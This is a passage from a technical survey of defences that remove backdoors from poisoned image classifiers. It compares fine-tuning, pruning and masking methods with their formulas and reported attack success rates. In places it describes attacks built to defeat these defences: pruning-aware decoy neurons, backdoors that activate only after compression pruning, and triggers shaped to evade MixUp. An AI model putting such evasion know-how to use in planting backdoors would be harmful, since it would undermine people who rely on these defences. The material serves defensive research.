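*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) keeps plain fine-tuning but uses it twice. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on the clean set and freezes it as a "teacher". The original network, the "student", then trains on the same images with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta\sum_{l}\big\lVert \hat{A}_T^{\,l} - \hat{A}_S^{\,l}\big\rVert_2$$

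The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, compares $\hat{A}_T^{\,l}$ and $\hat{A}_S^{\,l}$, the attention maps of the teacher and student at layer $l$. These maps summarise how strongly the layer responds at each position in the image. The second term can be large even for an image that the student classifies perfectly, so it provides a training signal where the classification loss provides almost none.

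NAD's weakness is that its teacher comes from the same fine-tuning that often fails, and a student that copies a backdoored teacher is unlikely to lose the backdoor. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues measured an average ASR of 23.69% after NAD and 38.81% after plain fine-tuning, but NAD still left an ASR of 55.04% on Blended. In Wei and colleagues' test on Blended, the ASR was 96.11% after plain fine-tuning and 97.69% after NAD.

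### FT-SAM, and where searching begins

FT-SAM, Zhu and colleagues' method, deals with the small gradients by measuring them somewhere else. Before each update it moves the weights to a nearby point where the clean loss is higher, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The procedure comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a general training technique that favours weights whose neighbours also have low loss:

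$$\min_w\ \max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(w+\epsilon), \qquad T_w=\mathrm{diag}(|w_1|,\dots,|w_d|)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the clean set and $\rho$ limits the disturbance $\epsilon$. The matrix $T_w$ allows larger disturbances to larger weights. FT-SAM solves the inner problem approximately in a single step:

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{T_w^2\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)}{\lVert T_w\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)\rVert_2}$$

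If two weights have the same gradient but one is twice as large, the larger one receives four times the disturbance. The method concentrates on large weights because their norms suggest they are more likely to carry the backdoor. After FT-SAM, weight norms had indeed fallen most in the neurons that responded most to the trigger. The average ASR over the ten attacks was 2.47%, with slightly higher clean accuracy than plain fine-tuning. On Tiny ImageNet, the average was 1.16%, compared with 41.76% for plain fine-tuning.

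FT-SAM's formula is a min-max problem, like those of I-BAU and ANP. Its inner step makes one adversarial change to the weights, and ANP's search normally takes only one such step too. ANP uses the result to choose which neurons to remove, whereas FT-SAM discards $\epsilon$ after each update and does not need it to resemble the backdoor.

A little algebra makes the border look even thinner. For small $\rho$, the inner maximum is approximately

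$$\mathcal{L}(w) + \rho\,\lVert T_w\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)\rVert_2$$

FT-SAM is roughly equivalent to fine-tuning with a penalty on the size of the gradient. A defender could add that penalty directly to the loss instead of perturbing the weights. FT-SAM can reasonably be grouped with fine-tuning because it doesn't search for a substitute for the trigger. But its results are weak evidence that a defender can do without adversarial steps, since it takes one at every update.

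### FST and D3: moving the last layer away

FST (Min et al.) and D3 (Wei et al.) have no adversarial step. Both push the last layer away from its original weights, which forces the rest of the network to adapt.

FST builds on the experiments with a reset last layer. Write $\theta$ for the weights that produce the features, $w$ for those of the last layer, and $w^{\text{ori}}$ for the last layer's original values. Starting from a random $w$, FST solves

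$$\min_{\theta,w}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta,w) + \alpha\,\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w\rVert_2=\lVert w^{\text{ori}}\rVert_2$$

The inner product $\langle w,w^{\text{ori}}\rangle$ multiplies matching weights and adds the results. It is high when the new last layer points in the same direction as the old one, and lowest when it points the opposite way. Without the constraint, training could keep lowering the penalty just by making $w$ longer. A defender cannot compute the backdoor features and push them away directly, so Min and colleagues use the old last layer as a proxy.

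The CIFAR-10 tests of FST covered 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, with all rates at 5% or below, where plain fine-tuning does worst. With 2% of the training data as the clean set, the average attack success rate was 0.52% after FST, compared with 7.90% after ANP and 22.09% after a simplified version of FT-SAM. Average clean accuracy fell only from 94.06% to 93.07%.

D3 takes its cue from the straight-line experiment. If going further removes the backdoor, the defender can ask for the greatest distance that keeps the clean loss acceptable:

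$$\max_\theta\ d(\theta_s,\theta_{\text{init},s}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta)\le\varepsilon$$

The training then minimises a version without the hard limit:

$$-d(\theta_s,\theta_{\text{init},s}) + \lambda\max\big(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta)-\varepsilon\big)$$

$\theta_s$ is the part of the network in which D3 measures distance. Wei and colleagues use the linear layers, which in a ResNet means only the last layer, because moving the whole network far from its original weights would make it overfit the small clean set. They also fix the overall size of these weights, because doubling every weight in the last layer would create a large distance but leave every prediction unchanged.

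The second term explains why D3 does not stall. Wei and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, which is the loss on an image when the model gives the correct class a probability of about 90%. Once the average clean loss falls below $\varepsilon$, the penalty disappears and training only moves the weights away from their starting values. Plain fine-tuning has almost no loss left to reduce at that point, so it changes the weights very little.

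The distance term is closer to FST's than it looks. If both sets of last-layer weights have length $C$, then

$$\lVert w-w^{\text{ori}}\rVert_2^2 = 2C^2 - 2\langle w,w^{\text{ori}}\rangle$$

so increasing the distance and reducing the inner product are the same thing. What separates the methods is FST's random restart and the way each one balances this term against the clean loss.

With 5% of CIFAR-10, D3 reduced Blended's attack success rate (ASR) to 0.22%, compared with 11.61% for FT-SAM, while clean accuracy fell by about 1 point. It reduced LF's ASR to 1.31%. When 2,500 generated images replaced the real training data, D3 left ASRs of 1.11% for BadNets and 0.20% for Blended. This partly addresses the objection that defenders rarely have images from the original training set, although the generator must still be trained on similar images.

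### NGF and FIP: protecting what the clean data need

NGF, from Karim and colleagues' 2023 paper, and its successor FIP rely on the Fisher information matrix:

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\ \nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x,\theta)^{\top}\big]$$

The average runs over clean images $x$ with their correct labels $y$. The $i$-th diagonal entry shows how strongly the probability of the correct answer depends on weight $i$. Both methods use these entries in a regulariser, a penalty that here discourages changes to important weights:

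$$L_r=\sum_i \bar F_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2$$

where $\bar\theta$ holds the original weights and $\bar F$ the Fisher matrix calculated there. If one weight has an entry of 4 and another 0.04, moving the first costs 100 times as much as moving the second by the same amount. The hope is that the backdoor depends mainly on weights that clean images hardly use.

NGF changes only the last layer, which has 5,120 weights in a CIFAR-10 network. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix:

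$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \eta\,F(\theta_L)^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}_p$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the classification loss plus the regulariser, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The update takes longer steps in directions that barely affect the answers on clean images, where an ordinary gradient step would be tiny. On the Blended attack, Karim and colleagues report an ASR of 97.29% after ordinary training of the last layer and 0.38% after NGF.

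Karim and colleagues attribute the difference to ordinary gradient descent getting stuck in bad local minima when it trains so few weights. That cannot be right for this layer, because training a linear last layer on fixed features with the usual loss is a convex problem, which has no bad local minima. Ordinary training was probably just slow. When they ran it for 2,500 passes, Blended's ASR fell to 7.13%, though BadNets' was still 82.34%. At poisoning rates of 10% and above, Min and colleagues reduced ASR below 5% for all their attacks by training only the last layer, using learning rates at least 30 times higher than Karim and colleagues'.

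NGF's results also suggest that a last layer can sometimes separate overlapping features, though overlap seems to make the repair harder. On the Blended network with 1% poisoning, Min and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 10.73% after NGF, compared with 98.98% after ordinary last-layer training. Accuracy fell by about 3.6 points. NGF did much worse against the label-consistent attack, which still succeeded 59.08% of the time.

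Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, return to ordinary gradient steps and add a second penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\eta_F\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)+\frac{\eta_r}{2}L_r$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $F$, which equals the average squared length of the gradient over the clean images. FT-SAM's weight perturbation penalises nearly the same quantity, so FIP comes close to replacing FT-SAM's adversarial step with a formula.

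FIP's faster version factors each weight matrix as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ and tunes only the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, which set the strength of each pattern in the matrix. In a layer with 256 output channels, 128 input channels and 5×5 filters, it tunes 256 numbers instead of 819,200. Across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10 with a 1% clean set, the fast version lowered the ASR by 95.86 points on average and clean accuracy by 2.28. Without the protective term $L_r$, accuracy was about 2.5 points lower.

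### Do backdoors sit in sharp minima?

The penalty on $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is based on a claim about the shape of the loss. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, and smooth or flat if they do not. Karim and colleagues argue that a network ends up in a sharper minimum when it has to learn both the proper task and the backdoor, and that moving the network to a smoother minimum removes the backdoor.

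They measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. This eigenvalue gives the loss's greatest curvature in any direction. It was between 564 and 716 for four backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 20.1 for a clean network. After NGF it was below 3. If these figures are right, purification made the networks much smoother than one that had never had a backdoor, rather than returning them to normal.

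The NGF and FIP papers list the same starting values for the same four attacks but define the loss differently, so it is unclear which loss the figures describe. The NGF paper specifies clean images, while the FIP paper includes triggered images with their true labels. A working backdoor makes the network misclassify nearly all those triggered images, so the FIP paper's loss is high and the network is not at a minimum of it. High curvature in that loss might show little more than that the backdoor works.

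The two papers also give identical curvatures and ASRs for NGF and FIP on all four attacks, to two decimal places, although the algorithms are different and change different weights. The FIP paper also reports that ANP ends in a smooth region, and takes this as a sign that successful removal generally ends in one. Its largest eigenvalues for ANP are 8.42, 8.65, 9.41 and 11.34. The NGF paper's values for plain fine-tuning are 4.42, 4.65, 3.41 and 2.34, with the same decimals in the same order. Separate measurements are very unlikely to match like this, so the two tables should not count as independent evidence until someone else repeats the work.

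Even at face value, the results do not show that smoothness removes the backdoors. When Karim and colleagues left out the smoothness penalty, $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$, the success rates of eight attacks still fell from about 100% to between 2.7% and 6.4%. With the penalty, they fell to between 0.1% and 2.6%. The penalty accounts for only the last few percentage points, although the rest of the training may also have made the network smoother.

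Some evidence suggests that smoothness and backdoors conflict. When Karim and colleagues added a smoothness penalty while training a BadNets network, the backdoor became harder to insert. At the strongest setting, its attack success rate (ASR) was 76.04% instead of 100%.

Wei and colleagues ran a more telling test. They used SAM to train backdoored networks towards flat minima, with a larger budget pushing for a flatter one. The backdoors still worked at least 90% of the time. These are the ASRs for BadNets after each repair, next to the results for an ordinary BadNets network:

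| Repair | Ordinary network | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.48% | 26.30% | 33.01% | 71.24% |
| FT-SAM | 2.28% | 17.74% | 36.34% | 54.79% |
| D3 | 0.74% | 0.76% | 0.72% | 1.24% |

On Blended, FT-SAM left an attack success rate between 72.71% and 91.93%, while D3 left at most 2.74%. A backdoor therefore does not need to sit in a sharp minimum. A flat one protects it from methods that rely on the clean loss to push the weights away, but D3 pushes them away even when the minimum is flat. Distance from the original weights seems to explain removal better than smoothness does, and FT-SAM may work mainly because it moves the large weights that plain fine-tuning leaves alone.

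## The case for pruning and masking neurons

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a network, although most of them probably have little to do with the backdoor. People who favour pruning think a defender can be more selective. If the backdoor depends on a limited set of neurons, the defender can remove them or reduce their output and leave the rest unchanged. In an image network, a "neuron" usually means a channel, which is one filter and the map of responses it produces.

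Pruning or masking neurons removes a backdoor only if the backdoor sits mostly in neurons that the network doesn't need for its intended task, and if the defender can find those neurons without the trigger. Pruning methods differ mainly in the evidence they use to identify these neurons.

### Fine-Pruning: dormant neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) argues that a network can learn a backdoor without getting worse at its proper task only if it has spare capacity. It therefore looks for the backdoor in dormant neurons, whose output on ordinary inputs is zero or close to it. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. Pruning stops when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount, 4 points in the paper's tests.

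Pruning first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes nothing. It then removes neurons that respond only to the trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR) drops sharply while accuracy holds. After that, it removes neurons that the proper task needs, and accuracy starts to fall. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the ASR dropped sharply after they had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. Pruning alone cut the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

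They then designed an attack to defeat their own defence. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its dormant neurons, and trains the remaining neurons on poisoned data, so the backdoor has to share neurons with the intended task. The attacker then puts the removed neurons back, with lower biases so that they stay dormant. Pruning removes these decoys and leaves the backdoor intact. In the face network, the backdoor survived until accuracy on clean inputs fell below 23%.

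Their answer was to fine-tune after pruning. A neuron whose output is zero on every clean image gets no gradient, so fine-tuning on clean images cannot change it. Pruning removes these neurons. Fine-tuning can change the shared neurons, which pruning has to leave in place. These are the ASRs:

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
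| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Spoken digits | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The traffic-sign attack has no target class. Any wrong answer counts as a success there, which partly explains the high remaining rates.

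A backdoor can share neurons with the proper task even if the attacker did not plan it. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Pruning with the same 4-point limit left the ASR unchanged in three tests. The two largest drops in the other tests were 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 14 and 27. According to the paper, this is because the network learns the trigger with neurons that clean samples already use, so there is no dormant neuron to remove. That seems plausible, although it would apply to many attacks that work only through the training data.

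### CLP: sensitive channels

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, instead use each channel's sensitivity to small changes in the image as the clue. A small trigger changes the network's answer completely, so some channels must react strongly to it. A function's Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity as the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it.

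The exact constant is hard to compute for a channel deep inside a network, but the weights give an upper bound:

$$\lVert F_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\text{Lip}} \;\le\; \lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert\,\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $F_k^{(l)}$ is the function from the image to channel $k$ of layer $l$, $w_k^{(l)}$ holds that channel's incoming weights, and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the largest factor by which layer $i$ can stretch its input. All channels in a layer share the same product of $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ terms, so the defender only has to compare the sizes of the channels' incoming weights. CLP removes a channel if the size of its weights is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's average. With an average of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.2 and $u=3$, it removes every channel whose weights have a size above 1.6.

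CLP uses no images, so the defender doesn't need a clean set. To check whether high bounds indicate backdoor channels, Zheng and colleagues added the real trigger to images and measured how much each channel's activation changed in a BadNets network. The channels that changed most usually had abnormally high bounds. FT-SAM relies on much the same correlation when it focuses on large weights.

With $u=3$, CLP reduced the average ASR of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.72% to 2.81%, and accuracy fell by only 0.67 points. CLP also works when the attack has no single target class. Against an all-to-all BadNets attack, it left an ASR of 1.06%, while ANP left 86.22%. But the best value of $u$ depends on the network. Values between 3 and 4 suited most of the architectures tested, but VGG-16 needed about 9, and a defender without the trigger cannot measure the ASR to find the best value.

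Lin, Liu and colleagues got a very different result in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities* (2024). When they ran CLP against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was still 78.01%, and the ASR for Blended stayed at 99.74%. They suspect the network's architecture is the reason. CLP merges each convolution with the normalisation step that follows it before measuring the weights, but they used a variant of ResNet-18 that normalises before the convolution. If they are right, CLP's clue is reliable only in networks that normalise after the convolution.

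### RNP and TSBD: damaging the network to expose the backdoor

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, find suspicious neurons by deliberately making the network forget its proper task. Their method, RNP, has three steps:

1. Unlearn. Change all the weights to increase the loss on the clean set, until accuracy is close to random guessing. The clean images do not contain the trigger, so the backdoor mostly survives.
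2. Recover. Freeze the damaged weights $\hat\theta$ and learn one mask for each filter by solving $\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\mathcal{L}(m\odot\hat\theta)$ on the same images.
3. Prune. Go back to the original network and remove the filters whose masks are below a threshold.

The recovery step has to be coarser than the unlearning, because if it could adjust every weight, it would reverse the damage without revealing the backdoor neurons. It therefore adjusts only one number per filter, a mask that scales the filter. Li and colleagues say that the network reuses its backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean features, which drives their masks towards zero. They also found that the unlearned network tends to assign every clean image to the attacker's target class, so a simpler explanation may be that turning down the filters that favour this class restores accuracy.

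The defender can use this tendency to identify a candidate target class without reconstructing a trigger. It doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, since a damaged clean network could also favour one class.

RNP's first step is close to a trigger search because, like ANP's search, it increases the error on clean images. But ANP repeats a small, bounded disturbance throughout its optimisation, whereas RNP makes a single large change. Like FT-SAM, RNP is a borderline case between the two groups of methods.

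In one BadNets network, removing 41 neurons reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.20% with no significant loss of accuracy. With 500 clean images, RNP did better than ANP against nine of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues accept that clean and backdoor neurons can overlap, in which case pruning the backdoor also removes neurons that the network uses for clean inputs.

Lin and colleagues look at the unlearning itself. For each neuron $k$ they add up how far its weights moved:

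$$\text{NWC}_k=\sum_i\big|\theta^{\text{ul}}_{ki}-\theta^{\text{bd}}_{ki}\big|$$

where $\theta^{\text{bd}}$ holds the backdoored network's weights and $\theta^{\text{ul}}$ the weights after unlearning. They compared this "neuron weight change" with the change in a second experiment, in which they used the real trigger to unlearn the backdoor instead of the proper task. The neurons that moved most in one experiment also tended to move most in the other. A defender can run only the clean experiment, but it seems to point to the right neurons.

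This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who say that clean unlearning leaves the backdoor neurons largely unchanged, but both accounts can be partly right. Lin and colleagues found that these neurons respond more strongly to triggered images after clean unlearning. The neurons' weights change a lot, but the backdoor keeps working.

TSBD picks the 15% of neurons that changed most, sets the 70% of their weights that changed most to zero, and then fine-tunes the network. Zeroing individual weights instead of whole neurons preserves much more accuracy. When just enough weights were zeroed to reduce the BadNets ASR to nearly zero, the network was still 80.94% accurate, compared with 69.53% when whole neurons were zeroed. Even neurons that are heavily involved in the backdoor evidently contribute a fair amount to the network's normal predictions.

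The fine-tuning then restores accuracy but can also bring back some of the backdoor. On Blended, the ASR rose from 0% to 6.39% after plain fine-tuning. TSBD therefore adds a penalty on the size of the gradient, which held the ASR to 2.61%. To approximate this penalty, TSBD still uses an adversarial step, nearly the same one that FT-SAM takes.

Across eight attacks, TSBD reduced the average attack success rate from 97.29% to 2.18%, while average accuracy rose from 91.34% to 91.70%. It worked less well at a poisoning rate of 1%, perhaps because the weights of the backdoor neurons then change less during unlearning.

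### Logit-Margin Repulsion: fine-tuning against the target class

Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), combine fine-tuning and pruning. Their method, LMR, first uses unlearning to estimate the target class $c$. A trigger works by raising the score of this class (its logit) until it is the highest, so LMR trains the network to keep a safety margin on clean images of all the other classes. It penalises

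$$\max\Big(0,\; z_c-\max_{j\ne c} z_j+m_1\Big)$$

where $z_j$ is the score of class $j$ and $m_1$ is the margin, normally 3. Suppose the target class is "aeroplane", and a frog photograph scores 8 for "frog" and 6 for "aeroplane". The penalty is $6-8+3=1$, and it disappears once the aeroplane score is 5 or lower. A trigger then has to push the score further to change the answer.

During this stage, LMR leaves images of the target class out of the ordinary classification loss and adds a smaller penalty for images whose correct class does not score clearly above the others. It then prunes the last-layer inputs whose connections to the target class changed most, keeps them at zero, and fine-tunes the network to restore accuracy on that class.

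Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 96.80% to 0.53% and accuracy fell by about half a point. Most of the drop in ASR may come from the fine-tuning. In a BadNets test set up so that plain fine-tuning would fail, the ASR was still 92.70% after plain fine-tuning. Adding the margin penalty lowered it to 69.57% with a margin of 1 and 4.84% with a margin of 10, and the full set of losses lowered it to 0.69%. The test varied only the losses, so it is hard to tell how much the pruning adds.

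LMR also depends on finding the right target class. Yang and colleagues report finding it in every test, but an all-to-all attack has no single target class.

Yang and colleagues also tested an attack whose backdoor stays inactive until someone prunes the network to make it smaller. Its ASR was 0.40% before pruning and 99.99% after half the network had been removed. When they applied a defence first and then pruned for size, the ASR was 83.01% with Fine-Pruning, 7.56% with RNP and 1.54% with LMR.

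### Why the results disagree

Results for the same pruning method vary widely from one paper to another. These are average ASRs on CIFAR-10 after each repair:

| Method | Tested by Zheng and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Karim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 39.3% | 54.7% | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| ANP | 18.2% | 36.5% | – | 6.7% |
| CLP | 2.8% | 78.0% | – | – |
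| RNP | – | 29.3% | 13.6% | 7.3% |

The columns cover different attacks and slightly different networks, so some variation in the results is expected. Lin and colleagues got the worst results even though they gave the methods 5% of the training data, compared with 1% in the other columns, so a shortage of clean data doesn't explain the variation.

One reason seems to be that the clues differ in quality. Lin and colleagues compared the neurons that each method selects with those that react most to the real trigger. Their own measure matched more closely than those of Fine-Pruning, CLP, ANP and RNP at every proportion they tried.

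The cut-off also causes trouble, because pruning either keeps a neuron or removes it entirely, and a cut-off that suits one network can be badly wrong for another. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a single feature-space attack accounts for most of RNP's average, which would be 2.8% without it. In Lin and colleagues' tests, RNP left the SIG network's ASR and accuracy unchanged, apparently because it pruned nothing that mattered. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced the average ASR to 0.02%, but accuracy fell from 56.22% to 32.24%.

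### NFT: turning neurons down

In *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning*, Karim and colleagues propose neural mask fine-tuning (NFT), which learns a fractional mask for each neuron. Because NFT never removes a neuron outright, it doesn't need a cut-off for deciding which ones to remove.

NFT trains these masks on mixed images. MixUp is a common form of data augmentation that blends two training examples and their labels:

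$$\tilde x_{ij}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y_{ij}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

With $\lambda=0.7$, a frog and a truck become a picture that is 70% frog and 30% truck, and so does the label. NFT draws $\lambda$ at random from a Beta distribution and minimises the average loss over all pairs from the clean set:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{mix}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\,\ell\big(\tilde y_{ij},\,f_\theta(\tilde x_{ij})\big)$$

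These blends are meant to stand in for triggered images. If the network learns to give sensible answers when something foreign is mixed into a picture, it may also learn to ignore the trigger. The blends also keep the loss from falling to zero, so training doesn't stall as it does in plain fine-tuning.

The weights themselves stay frozen. If $\Theta_l^{(i)}$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, the repaired network uses $m_l^{(i)}\Theta_l^{(i)}$. A single mask therefore scales all the incoming weights of a neuron together. The full problem is

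$$\min_{M}\ \mathcal{L}^{\text{mix}}(\theta\odot M)+\eta_c\lVert M_0-M\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu(l)\le m_l^{(i)}\le 1$$

where $M$ contains all the masks and $M_0$ their starting values, which are all 1.

The lower limit $\mu(l)=\alpha e^{-\beta l}$ decreases in deeper layers. With $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.5$, a neuron in layer 2 keeps at least 29% of its strength, one in layer 5 keeps at least 7%, and one in layer 10 can fall to about 0.5%. After each update, NFT resets any mask outside its limits to the nearest permitted value. It does not change the biases or the first layer. Karim and colleagues found that unfreezing the biases made almost no difference to the ASR but lowered accuracy by another half a point.

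The schedule assumes that backdoors are mainly in the later layers. To test this, Karim and colleagues tried to hide a backdoor in the early layers, as an attacker might. They froze the last five convolutional layers of a clean network and retrained the rest on poisoned data. With half the training data poisoned, the Trojan attack reached an attack success rate of 73.49%, but clean accuracy was only 57.76%, which any user would notice.

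The last part of the formula is the L1 regulariser, which adds up how far the masks have moved from 1. It works in the opposite direction to AWM's penalty, which pushes masks towards 0. Its strength is $\eta_c=5\times10^{-4}/n_c$, where $n_c$ is the number of clean images per class. If training lowers every mask to 0.5 in a network with 4,810 neurons, the penalty is about 0.02 with 50 images per class, which is too small to matter much. With one image per class, it is about 1.2, enough to outweigh a large improvement in the loss. The regulariser is meant to prevent overfitting, so it matters most when the clean set is tiny. With 10 or 100 clean images in total, leaving it out lowered accuracy by around 7 points.

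Karim and colleagues compared NFT with five other methods on 14 attacks, all with a poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10. These are the average falls in percentage points:

| Method | Fall in ASR | Fall in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NFT | 95.56 | 1.81 |
| ANP | 92.63 | 5.94 |
| FT-SAM | 92.61 | 4.26 |
| RNP | 92.06 | 2.95 |
| AWM | 91.21 | 3.71 |
| I-BAU | 88.10 | 4.66 |

NFT was also the fastest of the six. It left the attack success rate below 5% for 11 of the 14 attacks and did worst against a feature-space attack.

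The gap in accuracy is more impressive than the gap in ASR, but it depends more on how well Karim and colleagues ran the competing methods. Zheng and colleagues lost only 1.49 points of accuracy when they ran ANP with 500 clean images, about as much as Wu and Wang did in their tests. A defender who tunes ANP well may lose no more accuracy than with NFT, though ANP left a much higher ASR in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

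### What the MixUp theorem guarantees

Karim and colleagues support NFT with a theorem that, under certain conditions, the MixUp loss is at least as high as the ideal purification loss (the loss on images with the real trigger). Lowering the MixUp loss would then limit the purification loss. I-BAU's guarantee is similar, but it uses a worst-case perturbation instead of mixed images.

The proof relies on these premises:

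- *Two classes and logistic loss.* The network gives a single score $f(x)$, which is positive for class 1 and negative for class 0, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{f(x)})-y f(x)$. Karim and colleagues say that similar conclusions hold for cross-entropy, but they prove only this case.
- *A network without curvature or offsets.* It must satisfy $f(x)=\nabla f(x)^{\top}x$. Networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input) do so almost everywhere, but only if they have no biases. Most real networks have biases or something equivalent.
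- *A second-order approximation.* The proof replaces the loss on a triggered image with
$$\ell(y,f(x))+(g-y)\,f(\delta)+\tfrac12\,g(1-g)\,f(\delta)^2$$
where $g$ is the predicted probability of class 1. This is accurate when the trigger changes the score only a little, whereas a backdoor trigger changes it a lot.
- *A mild response to the trigger.* The gradient at the trigger must be no larger than the gradient at the clean image, $\lVert\nabla f(\delta)\rVert\le\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$. Karim and colleagues justify this by saying that ideal purification aims to make the trigger unimportant. That comes close to assuming the result.
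- *A small trigger.* Its length must satisfy $\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon=R\,c_x\,\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]\sqrt d$. Here $d$ is the number of pixel values, $c_x\sqrt d$ is a length that every clean image reaches, and $R$ is the smallest cosine of the angle between a clean image and the gradient there.

The size limit turns out to be very restrictive. The calculation that follows is our own arithmetic, not Karim and colleagues'. Since $f(x)=\nabla f(x)^{\top}x$, the cosine for an image equals $f(x)/(\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert)$. This is negative for every image that the network assigns to class 0, so the formula presumably means its absolute value. With that correction, every trigger within the limit satisfies

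$$\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]\;|f(x)|$$

for every clean image $x$. The left side is the most that the trigger can change the score under the theorem's own premises. The right side is smaller than the score itself, because $\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]$ is below 1. So the trigger cannot change the sign of the score, and it cannot change the answer. The theorem covers only triggers that are too weak to work on the clean images. If a backdoor does work on them, at least one premise is false, and the theorem cannot explain how NFT removes it.

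The bound would be loose even if the premises held. Here again the arithmetic is ours. Take two equally common classes and draw $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Half of all pairs mix the two classes, and the correct answer for such a pair is a probability of $\lambda$ for one class and $1-\lambda$ for the other. Even a perfect network has a positive loss on these blends, and the average is

$$\int_0^1\big[-\lambda\ln\lambda-(1-\lambda)\ln(1-\lambda)\big]\,d\lambda=\tfrac12$$

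in nats, the unit of loss when logarithms are natural. The other half of the pairs can reach a loss of zero, so the MixUp loss cannot fall below 0.25 nats. A misclassified image costs at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$, because the network gives the correct class a probability of at most one half. A loss of 0.25 on triggered images is therefore compatible with failure on $0.25/0.69$, or about 36%, of them. With ten equally common classes, the same reasoning gives a minimum loss of 0.45 and permits failure on about 65%.

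### What the masks contribute

The masks may explain NFT's results if the theorem does not. Karim and colleagues tested NFT without augmentation on three attacks, using clean sets of 10 and 100 images. The ASR was only about 6 points worse than with augmentation, and accuracy was better. So most of NFT's effect came from the masks and ordinary clean images, at least against those attacks.

Adding strong augmentation to other methods had a similarly modest effect. Averaged over four attacks, it reduced RNP's ASR from 9.0% to 4.7% and FT-SAM's from 3.7% to 3.1%.

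Blended is an exception, or at least the choice of augmentation matters much more there. Karim and colleagues replaced MixUp with other standard augmentations and got these ASRs:

| Training images | BadNets | SIG | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 1.74% | 0.12% | 0.31% |
| Cutout (blanks out part of the image) | 5.33% | 5.34% | 100% |
| AugMix (mixes altered copies of one image) | 6.13% | 5.17% | 100% |
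| CutMix (pastes in part of another image) | 7.42% | 6.31% | 99.58% |
| RandAugment (applies random standard changes) | 35.35% | 4.83% | 58.48% |
| Adversarial examples | 5.89% | 4.15% | 8.56% |

When $\lambda$ is close to 1, MixUp changes an image in almost the same way as the Blended attack. NFT may do so well here because its training images happen to resemble the attacker's. If so, MixUp is in effect a good guess about the trigger's form, and an attacker could choose a form that MixUp resembles less. Adversarial examples were the only other option that came close to MixUp on Blended, but they reduced accuracy to 78.97%, compared with 93.17% for MixUp.

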